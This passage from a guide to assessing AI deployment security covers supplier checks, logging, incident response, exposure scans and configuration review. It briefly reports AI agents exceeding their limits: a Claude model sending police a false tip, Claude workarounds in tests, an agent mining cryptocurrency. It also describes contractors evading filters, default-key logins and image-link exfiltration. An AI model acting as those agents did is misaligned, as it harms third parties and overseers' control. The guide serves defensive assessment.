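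A company can end up using unapproved AI that nobody there chose. For example, a supplier may add an assistant to the accounting software in a routine update, and from then on the software may send invoices to a model the company has never assessed. An employee who uses the assistant has broken no rule. To find these features, the assessor has to review the software the company already owns and check what has changed.

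A common failure is to ban AI tools without offering a usable alternative. To test for it, the assessor can request a new tool as an ordinary employee would and measure how long approval takes. If it takes four months, people will use their own phones in the meantime, and a block on the office network will not stop them. NCSC-IE makes a similar point about Irish public bodies that give language models to only some of their staff. The restriction can be a sensible precaution, but it can also lead the other staff to use their own tools.

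In its breach study, IBM (2025) reported that only 34% of organisations with AI policies regularly audited for unsanctioned AI. The rest would have had little way of knowing whether their staff followed the policy.

### Supplier checks

For the supplier trace, the assessor works through the organisation's relationship with the company that rents out the model, in order. She asks who proposed this vendor, what the organisation asked it, who read the replies, what the contract requires and who has checked anything since. NSA recommends asking the main developer of an AI system for its threat model and taking the deployment's security needs into account when drawing up the contract. It also recommends examining the list of training data sources, if the developer will provide one. When part of the supply chain cannot meet the organisation's standards, NSA wants the organisation to understand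 that risk and accept it deliberately.

Good evidence includes a threat model that someone at the company has annotated. The contract with the vendor should cover how much warning the vendor gives before changing the model, how soon it reports an incident, how long it keeps customers' questions, and what it deletes when the contract ends.

Companies often stop reviewing a vendor once the contract is signed. For example, a company may have sent a thorough questionnaire in 2024 and received good answers, but never looked at them again. If the vendor has since replaced the model twice and hired a new subcontractor, those answers no longer describe the current service. The company may also have accepted every answer without asking for evidence. The assessor can pick one answer, such as a promise to delete users' questions after 30 days, and ask the vendor to prove it.

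Supplier checks also tend to focus on security and ignore the model's output. NCSC-IE illustrates this with a fictional public body that wants AI to recommend diplomatic strategies. Its consultants choose a model based on cost and performance, but the model's advice turns out to favour a foreign state's interests, which securing the servers would not prevent.

The assessment should also cover the supplier's own staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident at firms that label data for the AI developer Anthropic. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes, but only after someone outside the company tipped it off in April 2026. An assessor should ask for a list of every supplier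 account and find out who removes an account when a supplier's employee changes jobs.

Organisations that run open-source models also face these problems. IBM's 2026 study found similar rates of security incidents in open-source and vendor deployments, and concluded that how an organisation manages its AI matters more than whether it builds or buys it.

### Change and patch management

The assessor traces the model update backwards from the running system. The vendor's usage records show that the assistant switched to a new model version on 14 September, so she asks for everything that led up to the switch.

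NSA's guidance gives an assessor a fair idea of what a complete audit trail contains. It recommends keeping code, models, settings and tests under version control, to record who changed what and when. Before a new model version goes into use, the organisation should run a full evaluation and confirm that accuracy, performance and security are within acceptable limits. It should also be able to return quickly to the last version that worked.

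The company has the vendor's notice, a change request approved by a manager, and the test results on file, but the results are dated 16 September, two days after the switch. The developer explains that the vendor gave ten days' notice before withdrawing the old version on the 14th, and that the tests take twelve days. The company did switch before it had the test results, but telling the developer to test earlier would not fix the problem. The company needs either a faster set of tests or a contract with a longer notice period.

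The same trace raises the question of whether the operator can return to an earlier version of the model. An operator that runs its own model can keep the old file, but a company that rents one may find that the old version no longer exists, which would make its rollback plan impossible to carry out. The assessor should ask when anyone last tested the plan.

Many companies also define "change" too narrowly. They approve and test new software but let anyone on the project rewrite the assistant's standing instructions in a web form. Editing one sentence of those instructions can alter the answers as much as replacing the model, and so can adding a document source or a tool, or changing the rule for choosing which passages the model reads. If the company has an approved copy of the instructions, the assessor can check for unapproved changes by comparing the latest one with the current version.

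The US National Eating Disorders Association suspended the chatbot Tessa in 2023 after moving it to a generative AI system, because it had given people harmful advice about dieting. NCSC-IE attributes the incident to too little testing and risk assessment after the update. A conventional test could have confirmed that the new chatbot loaded and replied promptly, but to find the harmful advice, someone had to ask it the questions that a person with an eating disorder might ask and judge the answers.

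To assess patching, the assessor picks one published vulnerability in the orchestration software or the inference server. She checks when the company learned of it, who decided how to respond and when the patch was installed. She then compares the version in the patch record with the version that is running, which can differ if an administrator updated one copy and forgot another. Outsiders can sometimes detect an outdated version over the internet. How quickly the company should have acted depends on how serious the vulnerability was.

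### Logging and monitoring

A company can record everything its assistant does and still notice nothing. The assessor has to check the recording and the noticing separately.

The NSA recommends logging inputs, outputs, intermediate steps and errors, and keeping backups that nobody can alter. The assessor can test the logs by choosing one answer from last month and asking staff to reconstruct how it was produced. They should be able to show who asked the question, which passages the assistant retrieved, which model version answered and what it replied. Often they can't, because the gateway recorded the user, the orchestration software recorded the passages, and no common reference number links the two records.

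Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder. If a company deletes them after 30 days, it can't investigate a leak reported after that, but keeping them for years creates another store of confidential text that somebody could steal. The assessor can't choose the retention period for the company, but she can check that a named person chose it and that the company deletes the logs when it ends.

An assessor can test whether staff notice problems by causing a harmless disturbance. The NSA lists frequent or repetitive inputs as a possible sign of an automated attack, so she might send the same odd question 500 times on a Saturday night, within the limits of her authorisation, and see who calls and when. Typically, the monitoring software raises an alert at once but sends it to a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends.

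Even an AI developer can take a long time to notice what its own model has done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites. In one case, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police learned of it on 7 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Little harm followed, since the police website had marked the tip as spam and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it never reached an investigator.

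Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of the cases in Anthropic's report were found in a review of stored transcripts, which began in July and looked first at cybersecurity tests. An assessor should therefore ask how soon after an event someone reads the log, and how they decide which logs to read.

Ordinary monitoring still catches some AI misbehaviour. NCSC-IE cites a 2025 report by the developers of a system for training agents, describing an agent that began mining cryptocurrency without permission. Unusual network traffic revealed the mining. But the same method would probably have missed the police tip, because a short message typed into a public web form looks like normal traffic.

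Monitoring should also check whether the system's answers are still correct. The property company Zillow closed its home-buying business in 2021 after its pricing model failed to keep up with a fast-changing market and so overvalued houses. No attacker was involved, and NCSC-IE puts the losses at around $300 million.

### Incident response

For the last trace, the assessor picks a past incident. In August, an employee told the company's helpdesk that the assistant had quoted a colleague's salary. The helpdesk removed the file from the document store and closed the ticket the same day, which looks like a good response.

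The response broke down on the first afternoon, because the helpdesk had no rule classifying a leaked salary as a security incident. The assessor keeps going and finds that nobody checked whether the assistant had shown the file to anyone else. By the time the legal department heard about the incident in October, the logs were gone. Nobody asked how the file had got into the store either, and five days later the program that copies a shared folder into the store every Sunday put the file back.

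If an organisation says it has never had an incident, the assessor can trace a complaint or a near miss instead. If a busy system has had neither in a year, people probably don't know where to report them.

In October 2026 NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, written with two other US agencies, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that use them. The agencies recommend deciding in advance what counts as an incident or a near miss and how to score its severity, running drills, setting up a channel for outsiders to report problems, and working with independent auditors.

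An assessor can test most of the incident-response process in a day. She describes three invented incidents to a helpdesk worker and asks how serious each is. She asks for the date of the last drill and for one thing that changed as a result. She sends a report to the public reporting address and times the reply.

The agencies' definition of an incident covers significant actions that an agent takes without instructions from its operator or an attacker. It excludes a contract leak caused by a prompt injection, because the agent was following an attacker's instructions. A company that borrows this definition needs to cover both uninstructed actions and attacker-directed ones in its own plan.

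Roles are the least settled part of incident response. If a rented model starts to leak data, the vendor may have to investigate while the company warns the people affected, and each may be waiting for the other. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about the report from a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Until then, the contract has to divide the work between the vendor and the company. The assessor should also call the vendor's emergency number to check who answers.

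The assessor also needs to know who is authorized to cut off access to the system. The NSA recommends having a way to block suspicious users immediately and to cut all incoming connections in a major incident. Organizations often have the technical means to do this but no employee on the night shift who knows that she may use them without first asking a director.

### Retirement of old models and data

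When a company replaces its AI assistant, the project and its budget end, and the staff move on. The old server may keep running because nobody was assigned to switch it off. NCSC-IE names two risks at this stage: unsecured retired models and datasets, and undeleted logs and outputs.

The assessor asks what happened to the previous version and requests a record of what the company deleted and when. She checks the record by trying the old address and key, searching the storage for copies of the model, and reading the cloud provider's bill, which will include any forgotten machines.

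Document stores need particular care because deleting a file may not remove its contents from the AI system. To make files searchable, the software usually copies passages from them into a separate index. If someone deletes a contract from the shared folder, its text may remain in the index, where the assistant can still find it. A model that the company trained further on its own documents can also retain some of their content, and a vendor may have a copy of that model.

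The NSA recommends deleting models and cryptographic keys beyond recovery once the process that needed them is complete, but it also recommends archiving an encrypted copy of every release. Both recommendations are sensible, and the archive lets an organisation return to an earlier version. The organisation needs to set a date for deleting each backup, but the assessor will often find that it hasn't.

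There is little published evidence on how often attackers exploit retired AI systems. NCSC-IE's scenario, in which spies tamper with a water utility's outgoing system, is invented. The real attacks NCSC-IE cites alongside it were on Langflow and Ray, two popular software packages that were in active use. The retirement process is still worth checking, mainly because doing so takes little effort.

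### How common these failures are

NCSC-IE's 2026 assessment of Irish public bodies is one of the few published studies of these processes across a whole sector. It had five phases. The centre reviewed standards, guidelines and threat reports, then designed the assessment and presented the approach to GovCORE, its group for public bodies, to check that it was relevant. Next it sent GovCORE an online survey and held semi-structured interviews with representatives of some public bodies. In the last phase it analysed the material and wrote the report.

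The survey went to 77 people, and 12 replied (16%). They represented eight government departments and four agencies. The published percentages convert into these numbers of people:

| Subject | Answers from the 12 respondents |
|---|---|
| Current security | 9 had policies and some basic controls |
| Plans for the next 12 months | 7 would pilot new AI; 6 would expand existing tools; 3 would add security controls |
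| Main difficulties | Data quality (7); data protection (7); finding skilled staff (6); keeping up with developments (4) |
| Cloud-based language models | Open to all users (1); open to some (6); under evaluation (3); not in use (1); prohibited (1) |
| Staff understanding of AI security risks | 9 saw a concern and were addressing it |
| Shadow AI | 11 were concerned, 7 of them very |
| Supply chain risk from AI vendors | 9 were concerned, 6 of them very |
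| Tampering with models | 9 were concerned, 2 of them very |

Respondents said they wanted help such as advice on buying AI, a checklist of essential controls and a list of approved tools.

NCSC-IE also found that few organisations had monitoring specific to AI. None of the survey results in its annex covers monitoring, so this finding presumably comes from the interviews, and the centre does not say how many it held. The finding is consistent with the other evidence, but a reader can't tell whether "few" means two organisations out of five or two out of thirty.

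Twelve replies are too few to conclude much from. Even if the 12 were a random sample, the true share of bodies with policies and some basic controls could plausibly be anywhere between about 43% and 95%. The sample was not random, because the 12 chose to answer, and people who answer a security centre's survey may well be more interested in security than those who don't. Among all 77 people invited, the share could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 65 could have given the same answer, to 96%, if all of them could have. The results are best read as 12 informed people describing their worries, though it is still interesting that more of them planned to try new AI than to add controls.

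IBM's breach study is far larger. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition covered 602 organisations in 16 countries and regions and drew on 3,558 interviews. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, did the research, but IBM sponsored, analysed and published it, and sells the kind of security products the findings favour. The study found that 68% of organisations had no AI governance policy in place, with 35% having none at all and 33% still working on one. The 2025 figure was 63%, but with about 600 organisations in each edition, the five-point difference could be chance.

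About a third of the organisations in IBM's study had a policy, compared with three quarters of the Irish respondents. The two figures are compatible because every organisation in IBM's study had suffered a breach, Irish government departments differ from most organisations, and having "policies and some basic controls" is easier than having a finished governance policy. Both surveys also rely on people's accounts of their own organisations, which are weaker evidence than tracing a single update.

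According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), IBM also found that only 19% of organisations reported that their governance and security teams worked together, and that security incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% of the sample to 43% in a year. The rise is too large to be chance, but new behaviour may not explain all of it. In its 2025 announcement, IBM counted breaches "due to" shadow AI, which is narrower than incidents "involving" it. Companies that start looking for unapproved tools after a breach will also find more of them.

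## Assessing network exposure

An unapproved AI tool can be exposed to the internet for months without anyone in the company knowing, and any stranger with a scanner can find it. An assessor therefore examines the network from outside, to find which parts of the AI deployment strangers can reach, and from inside, to find where an intruder who had taken over one part could go next and what they could send out.

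### The outside view

The assessor starts by listing every internet address and domain name the organisation uses. The IT department's list is usually incomplete, so the assessor adds to it from cloud providers' bills, the organisation's domain registration account, and public certificate logs. A website needs a certificate to offer encrypted connections, and the authorities that issue certificates publish the names on them in these logs. If an engineer gets a certificate for a server called "assistant-trial", anyone can find that name in the logs the same day.

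An assessor needs both kinds of internet address, IPv4 and IPv6. IPv4 has about 4.3 billion addresses, and scanning companies can try them all. IPv6 has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a scanner won't find an IPv6 server without some clue to its address. Many machines have one address of each kind, and an administrator who blocks outside traffic to the IPv4 address can easily forget to do the same for the IPv6 address.

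Next she looks the organisation up in internet scan data. Companies such as Censys and Shodan continually scan addresses across the internet and let customers search the results. She searches for the addresses on her list and for the company's name, which may appear on a certificate at an address she didn't have. She should not limit the search to the usual ports, the numbers that direct traffic to particular programs on a machine. Ollama, a popular free program for running models, uses port 11434 by default, but Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found more than a quarter of exposed Ollama servers on other ports. Scan records can also be out of date, so she repeats the scan herself within the limits of her authorisation.

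An open port shows only that some program accepts connections there. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, needed more than that to identify model servers. They scanned the edge of the IPv6 internet, mostly home routers and similar equipment, in 73 countries and regions and found 281.9 million devices. They then looked among these for seven programs that run models or provide a chat page, in three stages:

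1. They tried each program's default port to see whether anything accepted a connection.
2. If something did, they sent it a web request and compared the reply with the program's usual one. Ollama announces that it is running. The inference server vLLM sends a "not found" message that many unrelated programs also send, so the team looked for the name vLLM as well.
3. They asked for information that only a model server would have, such as a list of its models.

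One Ollama server passed all three stages. Xie and colleagues warn against concluding from this that exposed model servers are rare, because routers seldom run models. They report only the final count, so we can't tell how often an open port turns out not to be a model server. Their procedure is still a good one for an assessor to copy. If she finds port 8000 open at one of the company's addresses, it could be vLLM or a web developer's test page, and the second and third requests will usually show which.

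The assessor then checks whether the service requires a login by sending each function a separate request without credentials. Xie and colleagues point out that a chat page can require a password while the program behind it still responds to anyone who contacts it directly. On an open Ollama server, a stranger can query the models, delete them, or create new ones with standing instructions of his choosing, according to insecurestack in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*.

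A login also offers no protection if the system accepts a publicly known example key. LiteLLM is gateway software that passes requests on to several model vendors. The cloud-security company Wiz tested 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways and found that 294 (9.6%) accepted an example administrator key (The Hacker News, *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin*, 2026). A scan would have recorded that those gateways requested a login, which would have made them look secure. If authorised, the assessor should therefore try the example and default credentials that come with each product.

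Finding the owner can take longer than all the earlier steps. Public records show who holds an address, but for a home or mobile connection that is usually the telephone company. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) describes this problem for industrial equipment, about 70% of which is on consumer and mobile networks. *Silent Brothers*, a study of exposed Ollama servers by SentinelOne and Censys, could not even classify the network for 16% to 19% of servers, depending on the method.

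To find a server's owner, an assessor working for the organisation has better sources than an outsider, such as which department pays for the cloud account, who requested the certificate and who last logged in. If nobody claims the server, the network team can block it and wait for someone to complain. This is crude but often works, and an open server holding confidential data needs blocking straight away in any case.

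### The DeepSeek database

A case from January 2025 shows most of these steps in order. Soon after the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model, researchers at Wiz checked what the company had exposed to the internet. Using public records and some probing, they found about 30 subdomains of DeepSeek's domain. Most led to services meant to be public, such as the chatbot, a status page and developer documentation.

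The researchers then checked for open ports other than the two that websites normally use. Two of the domain names also had ports 8123 and 9000 open, which gave access to ClickHouse, a database program that companies often use for logs. They requested a list of the database's tables and got one without logging in. One table held more than a million log entries, with users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. An intruder could have taken full control of the database.

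Wiz's researchers found the database within minutes. Wiz says they ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what was there, and that they told DeepSeek about the exposure. DeepSeek secured the database within hours, according to CyberScoop. Fortune (2025) reported the story on 31 January.

A check of DeepSeek's websites alone or a search for model servers would have missed the database. Wiz concluded that the immediate risks in AI come from the infrastructure and tools around it. Wiz sells cloud security and so has an interest in that conclusion, but this case does support it. Closing the database didn't show whether anyone else had found it first. The log entries went back to 6 January, but that doesn't show when the database became reachable. An assessor who finds a similar exposure should ask for the connection records before someone deletes them.

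### The inside view

The damage an intruder can do through a weak gateway depends largely on what that gateway can reach. Microsoft (2026) describes a break-in that probably began at an exposed LiteLLM gateway. Such a gateway may hold keys for the model vendors, its own master keys and database connection details, and anyone who can run commands on it may be able to obtain them. In tests of gateways with the example key, Wiz's researchers could also obtain access rights in the owner's cloud account.

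Network administrators limit this through segmentation, which means dividing a network so that machines in one part can contact another part only where a rule allows it. The assessor writes down which connections each part needs and compares them with the connections that actually work. If the company with the document assistant runs its own model, her list might look like this:

| Part | Needs to contact | Has no reason to contact |
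|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Staff login system, orchestration software | Document store, inference server |
| Orchestration software | Document store, inference server, mail system | Payroll, personnel database, most of the internet |
| Inference server | Usually nothing, since it only answers requests | Office computers, document store, the internet |
| Document store | The shared folders it copies from | Mail system, the internet |

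Reading the firewall's rules is a quick start, but the assessor should also test the connections from each machine. A rule may cover the server's old address, or someone may have opened a range of addresses to solve a problem during the trial and never closed it. The assessor should check the test system too. If it shares a network and credentials with the live system, an intruder can start with whichever is easier to break into.

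Tools can create routes that a network diagram doesn't show. Many companies connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which authentication is optional, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. Suppose a firewall blocks outsiders from a store of contracts but lets them contact an MCP server that searches the store and doesn't require authentication. Outsiders can then read the contracts through the server, even though every connection complies with the firewall's rules.

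Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026) reports that the servers, counted in May, were spread over 8,758 addresses and required no credentials to connect. The harm a stranger could do depends on the tools a server offers. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a range from simple disclosure of information to indirect access to internal systems. Censys retrieved lists of the servers' tools but never ran one, so it could not measure how many gave access to sensitive data or systems. An assessor with permission can test this by running a tool, preferably one that only reads data.

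The assessor also tests what the system can send out. From each machine, she tries to send a dummy file to a server she controls, then checks whether it arrived and whether anyone noticed. An inference server rarely needs to start a connection to the internet, so the company can block nearly all of its outbound traffic with little disruption. The orchestration software is harder to restrict because it may have to reach a model vendor, the mail system and several other services, so companies usually limit it to a short list of permitted destinations.

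Such lists leave gaps. Cloudflare (2026) reports that attackers get past traditional outbound filters by hiding their traffic inside well-known cloud services. Cloudflare sells network security, but an assessor can check this herself. If the company permits a whole file-sharing service because its staff use it, a thief can upload the contracts to his own account there. Where the service allows it, the rule should permit only the company's own account.

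Data can also leave without any outbound connection from the AI system. If an attacker gets the model to include a web image in its answer, with confidential text in the image's address, the employee's browser will send that text to the attacker's server when it loads the image. Rules on the AI servers can't prevent this, because the connection starts on the employee's laptop. The assessor can test for this by asking for an answer that contains an image from a server the assessor controls. A mail tool raises a similar problem, because the company wants it to send text to outsiders and a firewall can't distinguish confidential text from other text.

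### Counts of exposed AI services

Censys (2026) published the broadest recent count on 14 October in its yearly report on the state of the internet. The company scanned the entire public IPv4 address space for 44 AI-related products, including model servers, gateways and tools that link models to other software. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the number of addresses where Censys found at least one of these products rose 63%, from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026.

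The largest group by far was n8n, a program for automating workflows, with 113,926 hosts. People use it to connect AI models to services such as databases and chat, and it stores the credentials for those services. Of the n8n hosts that reported their version, 76.1% ran a release affected by at least one critical flaw. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) adds that Censys could read the version on 89% of hosts and that 67% exposed n8n's own port with no protective program in front of it. The median host was 103 releases behind the latest.

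OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, spread much faster. Its first release with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026. Censys found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 on 7 April.

The count has since fallen. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) cites just over 54,000 panels from the October report. Some owners may have closed their panels, and others may have lost interest. The self-published site longform.social traces many of the Chinese installations to cloud machines and developers' set-ups, and mentions mass installation events in Shenzhen in March. Machines from such events may not stay switched on for long.

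About 43% of the total comes from n8n, which began as a general automation tool, and some of its users may have no AI connected. OpenClaw had no control panel in October 2025, so its 54,000 panels could account for roughly half of the increase since then. Much of the 63% increase therefore comes from one new product, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly established AI software is spreading across the internet.

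The total also depends on decisions that readers can't see. In a preview of the report, Censys (2026) gave more than 294,000 addresses for 43 products, up from about 183,000. Both figures are roughly a tenth higher than those in the final report, but the growth is nearly the same, at 61%. According to a note on the preview, Censys later removed industrial devices that were probably not real. It may have cleaned up the AI count in a similar way.

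Mysterium VPN, which sells private internet connections, produced a smaller and more alarming count. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company's researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. Whether the other 98% were open to anyone depends on what counts as a gate.

In HTTP authentication, a server refuses the first web request and asks for credentials, using a standard code that a scanner can recognise. Many products control access in other ways. Some return an ordinary web page with a login form, which a scanner that reads only the code would count as a success. Others show anyone a welcome page but require a key before answering questions. If Mysterium's scanner checked only for the standard refusal, it would have missed both kinds of login, and the true share of endpoints with some protection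 could be much higher than 2%. Estimating how many endpoints were open would require asking each one for something that only an authorised user should get.

### Why the counts disagree

Published figures for Ollama depend heavily on the method used. The sources include the studies by Censys and SentinelOne, a quick search by Cisco researchers described in Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025), longform.social's comparison of Shodan's and Censys's records, and an estimate by the security company Cyera, cited by NewMaxx (2026).

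| Source | What it counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Tailscale, on Cisco's search | Results of a short search in Shodan, 2025 | just over 1,100 |
| Censys | All hosts in one day's data, September 2025 | 21,100 |
| Censys | The same, without likely decoys | 10,600 |
| Censys | Those that answered a prompt | about 1,500 |
| SentinelOne | Every host seen in 293 days | 175,108 |
| SentinelOne | The persistent core of those hosts | about 23,000 |
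| longform.social | Shodan and Censys compared, 11 May 2026 | 25,000 to 30,000 |
| NewMaxx, on Cyera's estimate | Servers exposed in May 2026 | about 300,000 |

Part of the spread comes from honeypots, fake servers that security researchers set up to watch what attackers do. Censys suspected honeypots because more than half of the Ollama hosts it found were in one of Amazon's networks, and over 70% of the hosts there ran 49 or more services. No host at Hetzner, the next largest provider, ran more than 26. Removing every host with more than 45 services halved the total. This rough filter will miss some honeypots that run fewer services and remove some real machines that run many.

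A single decoy can also appear in several product counts. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment in which a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, imitated servers for five AI products. A count of services would include this device five times, even though it would add only one to a count of addresses.

The length of the observation period affects the count even more. SentinelOne's total of 175,108 includes every host seen at any point in 293 days, and 36% of them appeared only once. Home internet connections often change address, so one home computer may be counted several times. The core of about 23,000 hosts is a better guide to how many servers an attacker could use on a given day, though The Hacker News (2026) and others led with the larger figure.

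SentinelOne also found that 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, and treated this as a sign that the hosts could run code and contact other systems. This probably overstates the danger. In Ollama, the tool-calling label describes the model's ability to write a tool request in the right format. Another program has to carry out the request, and the label doesn't show whether anyone has connected one.

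Some owners expose their servers on purpose. A company may want n8n to receive messages from other services on the internet, and a university might offer a model to the public. Xie and colleagues make this point about the services in their study. A scan can't show whether exposure was deliberate, but an assessor can ask the owner for the approval and the reasons for it.

Censys used version numbers to judge whether n8n hosts were vulnerable. Xie and colleagues note that this method can overstate the risk, because a supplier may have fixed a flaw without changing the version number, or modified the program so that the flaw doesn't apply. Some flaws also work only with particular settings, but Censys checked for this, and excluding those flaws lowers the share of affected hosts only to 75.9%. Hosts with hidden versions also make little difference. The 76,991 affected hosts Censys counted are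 68% of all the n8n hosts it found, assuming every host with a hidden version was up to date. If none was, the share would be 79%.

The median lag of 103 releases amounts to about four months, because n8n's developers publish a new release almost every day. A company that updates its software three times a year would regularly fall that far behind. But researchers and others disclosed more than 80 vulnerabilities in n8n in about nine months, so four months is still a long time to be behind. The version figures also don't cover weaknesses unrelated to the version, such as a guessable password on a fully updated server.

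Nearly everyone who publishes these counts sells something that helps customers find or protect exposed systems. Censys sells exposure management, Wiz and SentinelOne sell security software, and Tailscale sells private networks. This is a reason to look closely at what they chose to count, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. Censys halved its Ollama figure by removing decoys. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025), a research paper by the company's chief executive and colleagues, describes how its scans work so that other researchers can use the data soundly.

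A more serious limitation is that nobody knows how many of these programs are running behind firewalls. The 113,926 exposed n8n hosts could be most of the world's installations or a small fraction of them, so a company can't use the counts to estimate how likely it is to have an exposed server. Its assessor can still use them to decide which products to search for, and n8n and OpenClaw belong near the top of that list.

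## Assessing servers, software, model files and credentials

An outside scan can show that a company runs n8n or Ollama, but much of what makes such a program safe or dangerous is on the machine itself. So the assessor asks for read-only access to the company's machines and cloud accounts and does a configuration review, comparing each layer's settings with what they should be. She reviews every layer if the company with the document assistant runs its own model. If it rents the model, the graphics processors, inference server and weights belong to the vendor, so she concentrates on the orchestration software, the document store and the credentials.

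### Machines, graphics processors and containers

The bottom layer is the servers and their graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. The assessor lists the versions of the operating system, GPU driver and firmware and checks them against the manufacturers' security notices. The NSA recommends following these notices for ordinary processors and memory as well as GPUs. Companies often update the operating system automatically but go a year without updating the GPU driver, because the inference server works only with certain driver versions. Delaying the driver update can be reasonable if someone has read the notices and decided to wait.

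She also checks who can log in as an administrator, and from where. The NSA recommends that administrators use phishing-resistant login methods and do administrative work from specially protected computers. A typical failure on a shared GPU server is a single administrator account whose password six researchers know.

Most AI software runs in containers. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs and isolates it from other programs on the machine. In a sound set-up, the program runs as an ordinary user and can reach only the files it needs. Engineers tend to loosen these limits while getting the GPU to work. They give the container administrator rights or access to the machine's whole disk, then leave those settings in place. An intruder who takes over such a container can often take over the machine as well. The assessor reads the container's start-up settings, then opens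 a session inside it and tries to read a file that should be out of reach.

### Ray and interfaces that trust the network

A model that is too large or too heavily used for one machine runs on a cluster, a group of machines that share the work. Administrators start and stop jobs through a management interface, and some of these interfaces accept commands from anyone who can reach them. Their designers assumed a closed network that only trusted people could use. That assumption fails when an engineer opens a port so a colleague can connect from home, or when an intruder gets into any other machine on the same network.

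Ray, an open-source framework for running AI work on clusters, is the best-known example. In November 2023 security researchers published five CVE records about it. Anyscale, the company that makes Ray, responded in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had fixed four of the flaws but declined to treat the fifth, the lack of any login, as a vulnerability or even a bug. It argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send it, so anyone who can reach the interface is supposed to be able to run code, and the cluster's owner is responsible for keeping strangers out. Anyscale had considered adding a login but held back for fear that users would rely on it too much. It granted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add one later as an extra layer of protection.

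In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into Ray clusters that outsiders could reach. TechTarget covered both sides of the dispute, including Oligo's advice that every organisation using Ray should check for exposure and suspicious activity. Anyscale responded with a tool that lets owners check their clusters' configuration, announced in its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*.

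NCSC-IE writes that the attackers ran code, stole proprietary data and used "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the maker knows of them or has a fix. That label is wrong for the missing login. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, dates from 28 November 2023, and Anyscale discussed the flaw publicly two days later, so owners had had about four months to act on it.

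Anyscale described Ray accurately, and exposing a cluster to the internet would have been unwise even with a login. But many people install software without reading about its security boundary, and a login might have been their only protection. The dispute makes little difference to an assessor, who reports the problem if strangers can run code on the company's cluster, however the catalogue classifies it.

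*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a further campaign, which Oligo found in early November 2025. The attackers exploited the same missing login to take over clusters and join them into a self-spreading botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

Ray has since added a login, which was optional when it was introduced in version 2.52.0. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns it on by default for local clusters and version 2.61 for every cluster. Owners can still switch it off. Anyscale's *Ray security token based authentication* explains that each client sends a token, a long secret string, with its requests, and that Ray passes the token along internally.

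An assessor who finds Ray 2.59 should still test whether the cluster requires a login. According to Ray's documentation, if no token exists when an administrator starts the cluster's main machine, this version prints a warning and starts the cluster without a login. The assessor should also ask who has the token. All users and machines share it, so the company can't revoke a departing engineer's access without replacing the token everywhere.

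Searching the CVE catalogue is a poor substitute for that test. VulnCheck, a security company, registered a new flaw on 26 November 2025 because Ray 2.52.0 left the login off by default. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, the entry was rejected six days later through the CVE Program's dispute process, on the grounds that it was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and conflicted with the older record. NVD hides rejected entries from its search results by default. The older record remains, marked "Disputed", but lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected.

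An attacker outside a closed network can sometimes reach services inside it through an employee's web browser. Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Affecting ray package* (2026) describes a flaw in Ray's dashboard that allowed this. If an employee with access to the dashboard opened a malicious web page, the page could make her browser order the dashboard to delete jobs or shut down services. The attack worked only if the login was off, and version 2.54.0 of Ray fixes the flaw.

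### Inference servers and orchestration software

The assessor checks the inference server's version, the addresses from which it accepts requests, the user account it runs under and the folders from which it may load models. A well-configured server accepts requests only from the programs that need it, requires those programs to log in, and loads only approved models. The usual problem is that somebody copied the start-up command from a tutorial. Tutorials are written to get a model running quickly, so their commands may let the server accept requests from any address without a login.

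Orchestration software needs the same checks, plus a review of who can edit workflows. Many of these programs let users add their own code to a workflow, so permission to edit one can amount to permission to run programs on the server. The assessor asks for a list of everyone with this permission and records a finding if it includes people who don't need it, such as an entire purchasing department.

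Outdated versions are common, as Censys found with n8n, and the history of Langflow shows how much damage an old version can allow. Langflow is an IBM product for assembling AI agents and workflows on a screen. NVD has entries for four of its flaws that attackers have exploited:

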